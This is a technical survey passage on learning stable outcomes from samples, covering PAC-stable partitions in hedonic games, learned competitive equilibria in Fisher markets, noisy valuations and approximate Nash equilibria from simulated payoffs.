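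In top responsive games, players are optimists who care about their favourite subset of the group, and extra members beyond that subset only make the group worse. The class isn't learnable because it includes games in which players always prefer larger groups but may rank groups of the same size in any order. With 20 players, each player then has 92,378 unrelated values for groups of ten. Sliwinski and Zick nevertheless stabilize these games with a version of the top covering algorithm of José Alcalde and Pablo Revilla:

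1. For each player, find the sampled coalitions with the best favourite subset, and take the members common to all of them as the partners the player needs.
2. Follow these needs from player to player until each player has a set that includes everyone its members need.
3. Make the smallest such set a group, remove its members, and start again with the coalitions that contain only remaining players.

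Sliwinski and Zick's algorithm draws fresh samples at each step, so their formula requires about 43 million samples for 20 players at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, although only about a million coalitions exist. If the algorithm reuses one sample throughout, no coalition in that sample blocks the result, so 346 samples are enough.

### How much depends on reporting an empty core

The first circle example assumes that a learner may report an empty core only if the core is certainly empty. Igarashi and her co-authors use a weaker definition that requires the learner to output a PAC-stable partition only if one exists. A learner could then always put all five players in one group. This is correct in the second game, and in the first game no PAC-stable partition exists for ε below 1/5.

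A small change to the example restores the negative result. If players 1 and 3 value each other at 0 and the other unseen values stay at −4, the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} is in the core. If players 2 and 4 value each other at 0 instead, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 1} is in the core. A partition with a loss below 1/5 in both games would have to put 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. But in the first game, {2, 3} blocks any such partition that keeps the two pairs in separate groups, and {4, 5} blocks any that puts them in the same group. Additively separable games therefore can't be stabilized under either definition.

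The examples for W-games and B-games don't depend on the reporting rule either, because the core is non-empty in all the games involved. Sliwinski and Zick mention a different relaxation that would be enough for W-games: a learner that can't find a PAC-stable partition may instead output an approximately correct game whose core is empty. Their method for learning W-games estimates how much one player values another by taking the highest value the first player gives to any sampled group containing both. A player never values a group more than its least-liked member, so these estimates are never too high, and any core partition of the learned game is PAC-stable. In the five-player W-game, however, the learned game has an empty core even though the true game's core is non-empty, so the learner's answer would be misleading.

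For anonymous games, the published example does depend on the rule. Under the weaker definition, a learner could always propose the partition into groups of two and five. Even when the core is empty, only 5 of the 107 coalitions that D can produce block this partition, so the loss is about 5%.

Fioravanti and colleagues derive a necessary condition from the pattern these proofs share. If a class of games can be stabilized, then for any sample, either none of the games in the class that agree with the sample has a partition consistent with it, or a single partition is consistent in all of them. Otherwise, the learner has no safe answer when D is uniform over the sampled coalitions and ε is below the probability of each. This condition is Jha and Zick's consistent solvability criterion with an exception for samples that no partition could satisfy. The weaker definition would also exempt individual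 games that have no consistent partition.

### Players who interact through a network

Igarashi and her co-authors place the players on a graph, such as a network of acquaintances, and assume that a group can form only if it is connected. Players may rank the connected groups in any way, and they prefer being alone to being in a disconnected group. Such preferences are generally not learnable. In a star-shaped network with 20 players, for instance, the central player can be in 524,288 connected groups, and knowing how that player values some of them doesn't help predict how they value the others.

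If the graph is a tree, however, the games can be stabilized. The algorithm chooses one player as the root, so that everyone else has a parent and possibly children:

1. It works from the leaves up to the root. For each player i, it considers the connected sampled coalitions that consist of i and players below i.
2. It discards a coalition if any other member j likes it less than the coalition it has already chosen for j.
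3. It chooses for i the remaining coalition that i likes best, or being alone if that is better.
4. It then forms groups from the top down. The root's chosen coalition becomes a group, and the process continues with the highest players still unassigned in each branch.

Every player ends up in a group at least as good as the one chosen for them in step 3. Suppose a sampled coalition X blocks the outcome, and let i be its highest member in the tree. The other members of X prefer X to their assigned groups, and therefore to the coalitions chosen for them. So X was available in step 3, and i must have received something at least as good as X, which contradicts the assumption that X blocks.

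Trees help because every connected coalition has a single highest member, whose choice can take everyone below into account. The core is never empty on a tree, but finding an exact core partition is computationally hard because there may be exponentially many connected coalitions. The algorithm avoids this problem by considering only the sampled coalitions, and it needs only the players' rankings, not numerical values.

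The result fails if the graph contains even one cycle. Suppose players 1 to k form a cycle, and D is uniform over three coalitions that together cover it: {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, …, k, 1}. Player 1 prefers the first to the third, player 2 the second to the first, and player 3 the third to the second. If one of the three coalitions forms, another may block it. These rankings fit a game in which everyone on the cycle likes the whole cycle best, and also one in which players 1, 2 and 3 like being alone best. No partition has a loss below 1/3 in both games.

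This proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the sampled coalitions compare with being alone. For cycles of four or more players, the proof works without this assumption if we replace the second game with one in which players 1, 2 and 3 like {1, 2, 3} best and dislike every other unsampled group. With only three players in total, the assumption is necessary, because without it all three together would be the only group left to try.

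The learner doesn't need to know the tree in advance, because it can find in polynomial time a tree that connects every sampled coalition that is connected in the true tree. Igarashi and her co-authors prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the tree must also keep the disconnected samples disconnected. But the learner can ignore those samples, because a disconnected coalition never blocks a partition in which everyone is at least as well off as alone.

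### Distributions that include every coalition

In most of the negative examples, D produces only a few coalitions. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore study the case where D is λ-bounded, meaning that no coalition is more than λ times as likely as any other. They prove that W-games without ties can be stabilized under this condition.

The algorithm learns the values, then goes through the players one at a time, pairing each with their favourite among those who remain. It works because most random coalitions are large and so include someone that a given member dislikes. If there are 100 players and D is uniform, at least 46 of them choose a partner while more than seven others are still available, so their partners aren't among the seven players they like least. Each of these players will leave only for a coalition that excludes all seven, which a random coalition does with probability 1/128.

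Nearly every coalition includes at least one of the 46, but which of them chooses first also affects who else can be in the coalition. A direct count that allows for this shows that at most 9/256 of coalitions, or about 3.5%, can block. These figures assume that the learner has the players' rankings right. In practice, it has to identify only the least-liked players exactly, which takes on the order of (λ/ε) ln(n²/δ) samples.

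Other classes may not benefit as much, for a computational reason. An efficient algorithm may take time polynomial in 1/ε. If D is uniform and ε is below 1/2^n, even one blocking coalition is too many, so a PAC-stable partition has to be in the core. An efficient stabilizing algorithm would therefore solve the exact problem in time polynomial in 2^n. Trying every partition takes longer than that, and for many classes no algorithm this fast is known, though nobody has proved that none exists. The obstacle would remain even if the algorithm didn't have to report an empty core, because in that much time one can check a proposed partition against every coalition. It doesn't rule out good results for larger ε, such as those for the fractional core.

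### Noisy preferences

The results so far assume that the sampled values are correct. In *Noise Robust Core-stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games*, Trivedi and Hemachandra (2021) assume instead that the learner sees α(S)·vᵢ(S), where the random factor α(S) is the same for all members of S but may differ between coalitions. They ask whether a partition that is PAC-stable under the noisy values is also stable under the true ones.

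By their main theorem, if the noisy loss is at most ε′, a new coalition fails to block in the true game with probability at least (1 − ε′)f. Here f is the probability that every member weakly prefers their assigned group to the coalition under both the noisy and the true values. But a coalition doesn't block if every member weakly prefers their assigned group under the true values. The probability of not blocking is therefore at least f, whether or not the partition is stable in the noisy game, and this already implies the theorem's bound.

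A simple additive bound is more useful. The true loss is at most the noisy loss plus the probability that noise hides a block. If the factor is always between 1 and 1.2, for instance, noise can hide a block only when some member would gain 20% or less by leaving. A larger sample reduces the noisy loss but not the probability that noise hides a block.

Trivedi and Hemachandra also bound the number of extra samples that noise requires in top responsive games, and work out the two-player case in full. Suppose each coalition's value is inflated independently with probability p, and both players appear to prefer being together. If the inflation is large, predicting that they do prefer it is wrong when the pair's value was inflated and at least one player's value for being alone was not. This has probability p(1 − p²), which is highest at p ≈ 0.58, where the prediction is right with probability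 0.62. At p = 1 the prediction is always right, because inflating every value by the same factor leaves preferences unchanged.

They assume that noise multiplies a group's value by the same factor for all its members, partly to keep the noisy game in the same class as the true one. This assumption doesn't keep additively separable games in their class. If player 1 values players 2 and 3 at 1 each, and noise inflates only the group of three, by a factor of 1.5, then player 1's noisy value for that group is 3 instead of 2. Player 1's value for each pair is still 1, so no additive values fit the data. An algorithm that relies on the structure of the class may then find no game that fits.

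### Parliamentary votes and groups of neurons

*Learning Cooperative Solution Concepts From Voting Behavior* (Lev, Lu and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to apply this approach to real data. It used hedonic games to group members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The data covered 147 politicians and 7,515 bills in the 20th Knesset. In one of the paper's models, each politician regards every other as a friend or an enemy and wants as many friends as possible in their group.

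The PAC-stable groups reflected the members' political positions and identified politicians known for departing from their party's line. The conference poster shows a governing coalition and the opposition parties, and marks three individuals separately, including Avigdor Lieberman and Orly Levy. The researchers judged these groups more plausible than those from standard clustering methods. K-means was too coarse with two clusters and produced an implausible mixed coalition with ten. This comparison tests how well the model describes politics. It doesn't test whether the groups are stable, because that depends on which groups politicians would leave their own to join, and voting records only show who votes alike.

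Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, used the algorithm for top responsive games to find groups of neurons that work together in three language models they had fine-tuned to score documents for a search query. A neuron's "preference" for another measures how strongly the two interact, for example how far the effect of resetting both to their weights before fine-tuning differs from the sum of the effects of resetting each one alone. Each neuron's value for a group depends on its three best partners in that group.

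Resetting a whole group in the models that ranked documents by relevance lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for groups from clustering methods. The clustering methods produced the same number of groups, but the group sizes could differ, which may explain part of the gap.

The PAC guarantee adds little here because they drew far fewer samples than it requires. One layer of the LLaMA model they used has 14,336 of these neurons. For that many, their formula gives about 24 billion samples per round, ignoring constant factors, but they drew 800,000 in total. The method also considers only interactions between pairs and puts each neuron in a single group, although neurons in early layers often have several functions.

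## Learning market prices and allocations from samples

A hedonic game has no money, so a learner can stop a coalition from breaking away only by finding its members better groups. In a market, the learner can also raise prices, because a buyer who prefers another bundle has no objection unless they can afford it. This makes stability easy to achieve, but it is hard to do so without leaving most goods unsold or giving them to the wrong buyers.

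### Fisher markets

A Fisher market has n buyers and k goods. Each buyer i has a valuation vᵢ and a budget bᵢ, and leftover money is worth nothing to the buyer. The budget is often artificial, as when a business school gives students points to spend on courses. We consider markets with one indivisible unit of each good. An outcome consists of a price for every good and an allocation, which assigns each buyer i a bundle Aᵢ, with no good going to more than one buyer. We write p(S) for the total price of a bundle S.

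An outcome is a competitive equilibrium if all buyers can afford their bundles and nobody prefers another bundle they can afford:

p(Aᵢ) ≤ bᵢ, and vᵢ(S) ≤ vᵢ(Aᵢ) for every bundle S with p(S) ≤ bᵢ.

Many definitions also require the market to clear, so that demand matches supply. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets*, point out that even a market with one item and two buyers with equal budgets may have no such equilibrium. At any price, either both buyers want the item or neither can afford it. If the budgets are 100 and 101 instead, a price of 100.50 clears the market because only one buyer can afford the item. Most of the results below therefore assume that all budgets differ, with b₁ the largest.

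Jha and Zick introduced the PAC version. The learner knows the budgets and sees bundles drawn from D and every buyer's value for each bundle. A bundle violates an outcome if some buyer can afford the bundle and prefers it to their own. An outcome is a PAC equilibrium if a new bundle from D violates it with probability at most ε.

### Sample size and the number of buyers

Jha and Zick state that the solution dimension is proportional to k, regardless of the number of buyers. For a single buyer, their argument combines two tests. The first, whether the buyer can afford a bundle, is a linear test on the k prices and has dimension at most k. The second, whether the buyer prefers the bundle, is the largest-value problem, which has dimension 1. They then extend the result to n buyers using their faulty rule for combined losses.

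That rule fails in some cases, including linear tests. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) proves that unions of q half-spaces (regions defined by one linear inequality) in d dimensions can have a VC dimension of order dq log q, compared with d + 1 for a single half-space.

In a market, however, all buyers face the same prices, and this rescues most of the result. Suppose the allocation is fixed. Let t(S) be the largest budget among the buyers who prefer S to their own bundle. Then S violates the outcome exactly when p(S) ≤ t(S), which is one linear test for all buyers together. By a standard result known as Sauer's lemma, varying the k prices produces at most (em/k)^k patterns of violations on m bundles, if m is at least k. There are at most (n + 1)^k allocations, since each good goes to one of n buyers or to nobody. Shattering m bundles takes 2^m patterns, so it requires

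2^m ≤ (n + 1)^k · (em/k)^k.

This limits the dimension to order k log n.

Even this slow growth stops once there are many buyers. At most k buyers can hold any goods, so if the buyers who place a positive value on S are ranked by budget, at least one of the first k + 1 holds nothing and therefore prefers S. Buyers further down the ranking therefore never affect t(S). For m bundles, at most m(k + 1) buyers matter. Replacing n with m(k + 1) gives a dimension of order k log k at most, for any number of buyers. With ten goods, the dimension is at most 162. This argument doesn't show whether the factor log k is necessary.

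This result depends on each good going to only one buyer. Suppose there are ten goods and 252 buyers, each of whom wants a different bundle of five. If all goods are free and the learner may give the same good to several buyers, it can satisfy any subset of the buyers. Only the bundles that the other buyers want are then violated, so the outcomes shatter all 252 bundles.

To find a sufficient sample size, one can count the possible patterns of violations over all 2^k bundles and apply the finite-class bound. With 40 buyers, 40 goods, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 11,500 samples are enough, although there are about a trillion bundles.

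### Stable outcomes that sell nothing

Setting every price to infinity requires no data and produces a useless outcome, but that outcome satisfies even the exact equilibrium condition above. No buyer can afford anything, so no bundle violates the condition, which doesn't require the market to clear.

Jha and Zick looked for consistent outcomes that come closer to clearing the market. They used a theorem that Eric Budish proved in 2011 while studying how to assign students to courses. Each buyer may receive only one of the sampled bundles or nothing, so the learner knows the value of every bundle a buyer could receive. After an arbitrarily small change to the budgets, there are prices at which every buyer can receive their favourite among the sampled bundles they can afford. This holds for any valuations, but some goods may go to several buyers and others to none.

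The theorem limits this mismatch only loosely. It bounds the sum of (number of buyers who receive the good − 1)² over all k goods by k²/4. With 100 goods, this allows every good to go to six buyers. Selling nothing gives a sum of k, which is within the limit whenever there are at least four goods.

The result also gives no algorithm, because Budish's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem. Jha and Zick note that finding outcomes in similar markets is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as a broad family of fixed-point problems that have no known fast algorithm.

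Viswanathan, Lev and colleagues (2020), in *The Price is (Probably) Right*, instead keep the rule that each good goes to at most one buyer and measure how much value the allocation creates. Their efficiency ratio is

(v₁(A₁) + … + vₙ(Aₙ)) / (v₁(A₁*) + … + vₙ(Aₙ*)),

where A* is the equilibrium allocation with the highest total value. Infinite prices have a ratio of 0. They give a fast algorithm for each of four kinds of buyer.

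| Valuation | Value of a bundle | Guaranteed efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | the value of its best good | 1/min(n, k) |
| Single-minded | 1 if it contains everything the buyer wants, otherwise 0 | 1/min(n, k) |
| Additive | the sum of its goods' values | 1/k |
| Submodular | extra goods add less to larger bundles | 1/k |

These guarantees, except those for single-minded buyers, assume that each buyer values their favourite good at exactly bᵢ, so a buyer with a larger budget counts for more in the total.

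### Why estimating the values can fail

In the indirect approach for unit-demand buyers, such as tenants who each need one room, the learner estimates a good's value as the lowest value of any sampled bundle that contains it. Buyers then choose in order of budget, largest first. Each takes the remaining good with the highest estimate and pays their whole budget for it, so nobody with a smaller budget can afford it. The last buyer receives any leftover goods free.

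This gives an exact equilibrium for the estimated values, but it may be far from an equilibrium for the true values. Viswanathan and colleagues show this in an example with two buyers, three goods and a distribution that produces only two bundles, each with probability 1/2.

| Buyer | Budget | Value of {1, 2} | Value of {3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The learner estimates that goods 1 and 2 are each worth 5 to buyer 1 and 4 to buyer 2. Buyer 1 might then receive good 1 at a price of 2, and buyer 2 might receive good 2 at a price of 1 and good 3 for free. But the 5 may come entirely from good 2, with good 1 worth nothing to buyer 1. If so, buyer 1 prefers good 3, which is free, and the outcome has a loss of 1/2. More samples don't help, because they only repeat the same two bundles.

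As with hedonic games, learned values would be safe if they were right for most bundles and never too high. No unit-demand valuation meets both conditions here. Since either good might be worthless, an estimate that is never too high must value each good at 0. It then values the pair at 0 too, which is wrong.

### The direct algorithm for unit demand

The direct algorithm of Viswanathan and colleagues avoids this problem by selling goods together when it can't tell which one the buyer wants. It first gives buyer 1 any goods that appear in no sample, at no charge. It then goes through the buyers in order of budget and does the following for each:

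1. Among the samples still under consideration for this buyer, find those with the highest value.
2. Take the goods common to all of them, and remove any that also appear in a sample the buyer values less. The buyer's favourite good in these samples must be among those that remain.
3. If an earlier buyer already has any of these goods, discard the samples from step 1 and return to step 1 with the rest.
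4. Otherwise, sell all these goods to the buyer for a total of bᵢ.

The last buyer again receives the leftovers free. In the example, buyer 1 gets goods 1 and 2 for 2. Buyer 2 would like the same pair but can't afford it, so gets good 3 for 1. No bundle violates this outcome. The total value is 7, and the best equilibrium has a total of at most 9, so the efficiency ratio is at least 7/9, or about 78%.

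The outcome is always consistent with the sample. If the algorithm discarded a sampled bundle for a buyer, that bundle contains everything some earlier buyer paid for, so its price is above the current buyer's budget. Otherwise, the buyer received something at least as valuable as the sampled bundle.

Buyer 1 always gets their favourite good, worth b₁. No other buyer can get more than b₁ from an equilibrium, and at most min(n, k) buyers can get anything. The efficiency ratio is therefore at least 1/min(n, k), which is only 2.5% with 40 buyers and 40 goods. Giving every good to buyer 1 achieves the same ratio, though that allocation might leave other buyers dissatisfied.

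No algorithm can guarantee much more for every distribution. Suppose D always produces the bundle of all goods, each buyer wants exactly one good, and the budgets are almost equal. Then the samples contain no information about who wants what. If the learner divides the goods among several buyers, each may receive only goods that someone else wants, for a total value of 0. If it gives everything to one buyer, the total is at most b₁, compared with about min(n, k) times b₁ in the best equilibrium. Randomizing the allocation doesn't help. If each buyer's wanted good is random, a buyer who receives a tenth of the goods has a one-in-ten chance of receiving the right one, so the expected total is at most b₁ for any allocation.

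### Independent goods

The algorithm does much better when each good appears in a sample independently of the others, because the samples then separate the goods. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it reaches an efficiency ratio of 1 if every buyer gets a good that ranks high enough among their favourites. For 40 buyers and 40 goods, each appearing in a sample with probability 1/2, the theorem covers markets in which every buyer gets one of their six favourite goods in equilibrium. It guarantees the best equilibrium with a probability of about 98%, but requires 2.56 million samples.

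This number is very conservative. When a buyer's five favourites have gone to others, only samples without those five goods are informative, and these make up 1/32 of all samples. In half of them, one of any two remaining goods appears without the other, so the learner can see which of the two the buyer prefers. Adding up each pair's chance of never being separated in an informative sample shows that 1,000 samples are enough to find the best equilibrium with a probability above 99%.

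The condition on rankings matters more. If all buyers rank the goods in the same order, the 20th buyer should receive the 20th good, which is the best one in only about one sample in a million. For arbitrary rankings, the guarantee depends on how much buyers disagree about what a good is worth. If no buyer values a good more than twice as much as another buyer does, the guaranteed ratio in the same market is about 7%.

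### Single-minded buyers

The indirect approach works for single-minded buyers. As in the key-people example, the learner estimates that a buyer wants the goods common to all sampled bundles the buyer values. This estimate never leaves out a good the buyer wants, so the learner never overestimates a bundle's value.

To find an equilibrium for the estimates, the algorithm goes through the goods one at a time. A good that only one buyer still wants is free. If several want it, the buyer with the most money left gets it, at a price slightly above what the next-richest has left. Buyers who can no longer afford everything they want drop out. (The printed procedure compares the price of a buyer's whole bundle with the money the buyer has left, even if they have already paid for part of it. It should use the original budget.)

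Suppose three buyers have budgets of 10, 9 and 8. The first wants both good 1 and good 2, the second only good 1 and the third only good 2. The first buyer pays about 9.11 for good 1 and has 0.89 left. The third then outbids the first for good 2, paying about 1.68. Only the third buyer is satisfied. At prices of 9 and 8, the second and third buyers would both have been satisfied, and the first could not have afforded both goods. The ratio is therefore 1/2, which is the guaranteed minimum for two goods.

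Finding the best equilibrium is hard even with full information. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single-minded market has an equilibrium that satisfies at least a given number of buyers. But for any sample, their algorithm guarantees that no buyer can afford another buyer's bundle and prefers it to their own.

### Additive and submodular buyers

Additive values are easy to learn, but the estimates are not always safe. The example with three goods applies here too, since a pair worth 5 may owe all its value to either good. Even with known values, no fast method is known for finding an equilibrium with indivisible goods in general. The direct algorithm for additive buyers has three stages:

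1. If one sampled bundle contains another, subtract the smaller from the larger. For example, if {1} is worth 2 and {1, 2} is worth 5, then {2} is worth 3.
2. In order of budget, sell each buyer their favourite bundle among those with no goods sold so far, for a total price of bᵢ.
3. Check every original sample. If a buyer prefers it and can afford it, "burn" one of its goods by making the price infinite. Choose an unsold good if possible, and otherwise take one from the holder with the smallest budget.

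Burning makes the outcome consistent, but it can waste goods that a buyer wants. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 9, the samples are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and buyer 1 takes {1, 2} at 5 per good. Buyer 2 has nothing and could buy {2, 3} for 5, so the algorithm burns good 3. Selling good 3 to buyer 2 for 9 would also have made {2, 3} unaffordable, because it would then cost 14.

The algorithm never burns buyer 1's goods, so buyer 1 gets a value of at least b₁. Additive buyers can benefit from any number of goods, so the best equilibrium may be worth up to k times b₁, and the guarantee is 1/k instead of 1/min(n, k). No algorithm can guarantee much more in general. If the sampled bundles don't overlap, the algorithm doesn't have to burn any goods. The ratio is then at least 1/2 if no buyer values a good more than twice as much as another buyer does.

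With submodular buyers, subtraction gives only a lower bound. If {1} is worth 4 and {1, 2} is worth 5, good 2 by itself could be worth anything from 1 to 5. The algorithm uses these lower bounds and takes as input a number cᵢ that is no higher than the value of buyer i's favourite good. If no remaining bundle is certain to be worth cᵢ, the algorithm considers the set of all goods that appear in no sample worth less than cᵢ. The favourite must be in this set, so the algorithm sells buyer i the whole set if no other buyer has any of it. The guarantee of 1/k requires cᵢ to equal the favourite's value.

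Burning produces a consistent outcome for any class of valuations in which the learner can put a lower bound on what each buyer holds. Viswanathan and colleagues leave open how efficient the outcome can be for gross substitutes and XOS valuations.

### Experiments with film ratings

To see how the algorithms perform on less extreme data, Viswanathan and colleagues built markets from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, with films as the goods and users as the buyers. A buyer's value for a film was their rating plus a small random amount to break ties, rescaled so that the buyer's favourite film was worth their whole budget. Budgets were random numbers between 5 and 6.

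The sampled bundles either included each film with probability 1/2 or had a fixed size of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The algorithms received between 5 and 5,120 samples, and the researchers repeated each test 100 times. They measured the loss on 1,000 new bundles.

The direct and indirect algorithms were compared for unit-demand buyers, who could each watch only one film because all the screenings were at the same time.

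| Market | Buyers | Goods | Which method gave the higher total value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' market | 50 | 30 | direct, except with very few samples |
| Buyers' market | 30 | 50 | both reached the optimum, direct often slightly sooner |
| Balanced market | 40 | 40 | indirect |

Giving two films instead of one to a buyer whose preferences are uncertain does little harm when goods outnumber buyers, but in the balanced market every extra film given to one buyer leaves another with none. The direct algorithm also gives a buyer nothing when it can't identify a good they want, which happens often when each sample contains ten films. The indirect algorithm guesses instead, and its guesses are rarely disastrous if each buyer values the films similarly. For instance, if no buyer likes their favourite film more than five times as much as their least favourite, it achieves at least 20% of the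 optimum.

In the sellers' market, the direct algorithm sometimes exceeded the value of the best equilibrium. It skipped some buyers with large budgets because it couldn't determine which remaining films they liked, and sold those films to buyers who were certain to value them. The skipped buyers might envy the others, but few of the bundles in D gave them an affordable alternative.

Both methods reached a loss near zero after about 100 samples, far fewer than the roughly 11,500 given by the general bound. The indirect method usually had the lower loss, even though only the direct one has a guarantee. But the narrow range of budgets made this an easy test. If every film sells separately for its buyer's whole budget, any two films cost more than 10 and no buyer has more than 6, so no bundle of two or more films can violate the outcome, even if the films match the buyers' tastes badly.

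The buyers' market was a better test because the indirect method left 20 of the 50 films unsold, at a price of zero. About 35% of three-film bundles contain at most one of the 30 films sold at a positive price, compared with about 0.05% of ten-film bundles. With few samples and small bundles, the indirect method had a much higher loss than the direct one.

For additive buyers, who could watch every film they received, no fast algorithm for indivisible goods was available for comparison. The indirect method therefore estimated values by regression and then computed an equilibrium as if films were divisible. With many samples, the direct algorithm achieved more than 60% of that method's total value without dividing any films. As the sample grew, the direct algorithm's total value fell and then rose, while the number of burned films rose and then fell. With few samples, the algorithm sells little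 because it finds few bundles that don't overlap. It must also burn the unsold films in the many other bundles that include sold ones.

For submodular buyers, the researchers scheduled the films in ten time slots and assumed that buyers gained nothing from watching more than 3, 5 or 10 films. In some cases, samples of ten films yielded only about a quarter of the total value that samples of three did, because the algorithm sells whole samples and most films in a large sample add nothing. The loss for both additive and submodular buyers fell to about zero after roughly 200 samples.

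### Divisible goods and new buyers

Jha and Zick also consider exchange economies, in which people trade divisible goods they already own. They state that if preferences are convex (roughly, people like mixtures), every sample has a consistent outcome that allocates no more of any good than exists, though some may be left over. This avoids the over-allocation in their result for indivisible goods, but the proof again uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no fast algorithm.

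Their proof also has a gap. It assumes that each person can afford a bundle they like at least as much as every sampled bundle, including those they can't afford. If one sample contains the entire supply of every good, a person who owns little usually can't afford any bundle they like as much.

Prices can also be learned from a sample of buyers. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) studies prices computed for one group of buyers and reused for a new group from the same distribution. If there are more buyers than types of goods, and a mild condition rules out coincidental ties between values, the old prices lead to high total value and little excess demand. This guarantee is about how well the prices work for the new market as a whole, whereas a PAC equilibrium is about new bundles offered to the same buyers.

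### Noisy valuations

Buyers may also be unsure what a bundle is worth to them. *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Noisy Combinatorial Markets* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2021) studies a market maker who can ask any buyer about any bundle but receives noisy answers. The buyers have no budgets and want the largest difference between value and price. Because prices may differ between buyers and apply to whole bundles, an equilibrium always exists.

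They prove that if every estimated value is within η of the true one, any equilibrium of the estimated market leaves each buyer within 2η of their best option. The bound is 2η because the estimate may be too high by η for the buyer's own bundle and too low by η for the alternative. Unlike the PAC guarantee, this one covers every bundle and limits how much a buyer could gain by switching. It also avoids the problem in the three-good example, because the market maker can ask about good 1 by itself.

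This takes much more data. For 20 buyers, ten goods and values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2,724 observations of every bundle for every buyer, or about 56 million in total, to make all estimates accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each new good doubles the number of bundles, although the number of observations per bundle grows only in proportion to the number of goods.

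A second algorithm asks fewer questions by ignoring bundles that can't be part of an equilibrium. By the first welfare theorem, equilibrium allocations in these markets have the highest possible total value. After each round of questions, the algorithm estimates the highest total value possible if a given buyer received a given bundle. If this falls short of the estimated optimum by more than the margin of error, it stops asking that buyer about that bundle. The same test wouldn't be valid in a Fisher market with indivisible goods, where budgets can prevent an equilibrium from maximizing total value.

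Areyan Viqueira and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated unit-demand markets and two models of spectrum auctions, in which some licences are worth more together. The second algorithm often gave better guarantees with far fewer samples. It can decide whether to drop a bundle using an upper bound on the optimal value of a difficult optimization problem, without solving the problem exactly. In a large market, a bound that was quick to compute saved samples and computing time. The researchers leave open whether their approach or direct learning is better when values are noisy.

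## Nash equilibria learned from sampled payoffs

The market maker in the last example estimated every value to within a small margin and then solved the estimated market. Researchers usually take the same approach to non-cooperative games, in which players choose their actions independently and the payoffs depend on everyone's choices. An action profile lists one action for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own action. Players may also randomize, in which case their strategies are called mixed instead of pure and they compare expected payoffs.

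A PAC guarantee for most deviations would be of little use here. If two players have ten actions each, a profile allows only 18 deviations, nine per player. The players know their own options, so a single profitable deviation is enough to give one of them a reason to leave the profile.

A small error in one payoff can also move the equilibrium, as in this game adapted from *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

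| | Player 2 chooses U | Player 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses L | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses R | 0.49, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always prefers U, and player 1's best reply is L, so (L, U) is the only equilibrium. If the 0.49 were 0.51, the only equilibrium would be (R, U), and player 2 would get 1 instead of 0.5. No finite number of noisy observations can rule out every such error. But (L, U) is nearly stable in both games, because player 1 can gain at most 0.01 by leaving it. The realistic goal is therefore an ε-equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than ε. In this section, ε is an amount of payoff, not a share of cases.

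### From accurate payoffs to approximate equilibria

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) studies games that are too complicated to write down but can be simulated. The analyst picks an action profile, runs the simulator and sees a noisy payoff for each player. Averaging many runs of every profile gives an estimate of the game. An "action" is often a whole strategy, such as a program for playing StarCraft. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of such work, on subjects from auctions to cyber-security.

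Let uᵢ(s) be player i's true expected payoff in profile s, and ûᵢ(s) the estimate. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true payoff, and s is an equilibrium of the estimated game. If player i changes their action and the profile becomes s′, then

uᵢ(s′) ≤ ûᵢ(s′) + ε ≤ ûᵢ(s) + ε ≤ uᵢ(s) + 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are accurate to within ε, and the middle step holds because s is an equilibrium of the estimated game. So player i gains at most 2ε by deviating, and s is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. The proof also covers mixed strategies, since their expected payoffs are weighted averages of the payoffs in individual profiles, and averaging can't increase the largest error. As in the noisy market, the gain can reach 2ε when errors of ε go in opposite directions.

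If every estimated payoff is within ε of the true payoff, every true equilibrium is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game. A list of all the estimated game's 2ε-equilibria therefore includes every true equilibrium, and every entry is a 4ε-equilibrium of the true game. Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, tested this on a game with one pure equilibrium. The list included that equilibrium in all 200 trials, and false entries became rarer as the sample grew.

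If the analyst can only solve the estimated game approximately, the solver's error adds to the bound. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses this larger bound for a game between an attacker and a defender whose payoffs come from noisy simulations. The proof does not require the game to be zero-sum.

A small error in one payoff can greatly change the total payoff in equilibrium. In the table above, a change of 0.02 raises it from 1 to 1.51. For this reason, Areyan Viqueira and his co-authors warn that the welfare of the worst equilibrium is hard to estimate even when every payoff is estimated accurately.

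### How many simulations

Two players with ten actions each have 100 profiles and 200 payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each payoff and requiring the 200 failure probabilities to add up to at most δ gives, for m runs per profile,

m ≥ ln(2 × 200/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 1,798 runs per profile, or 179,800 in total. With 95% confidence, every equilibrium of the estimated game is a 0.1-equilibrium of the true one. The argument again uses uniform convergence, applied to payoffs instead of hypotheses.

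The number of runs needed per profile grows slowly with the size of the game, but the number of profiles grows quickly. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs only 5,804 runs per profile, but it has ten billion profiles. If the game is symmetric, so that the players are interchangeable and only the number choosing each action matters, there are 92,378 distinct profiles, and about 310 million runs in total are enough.

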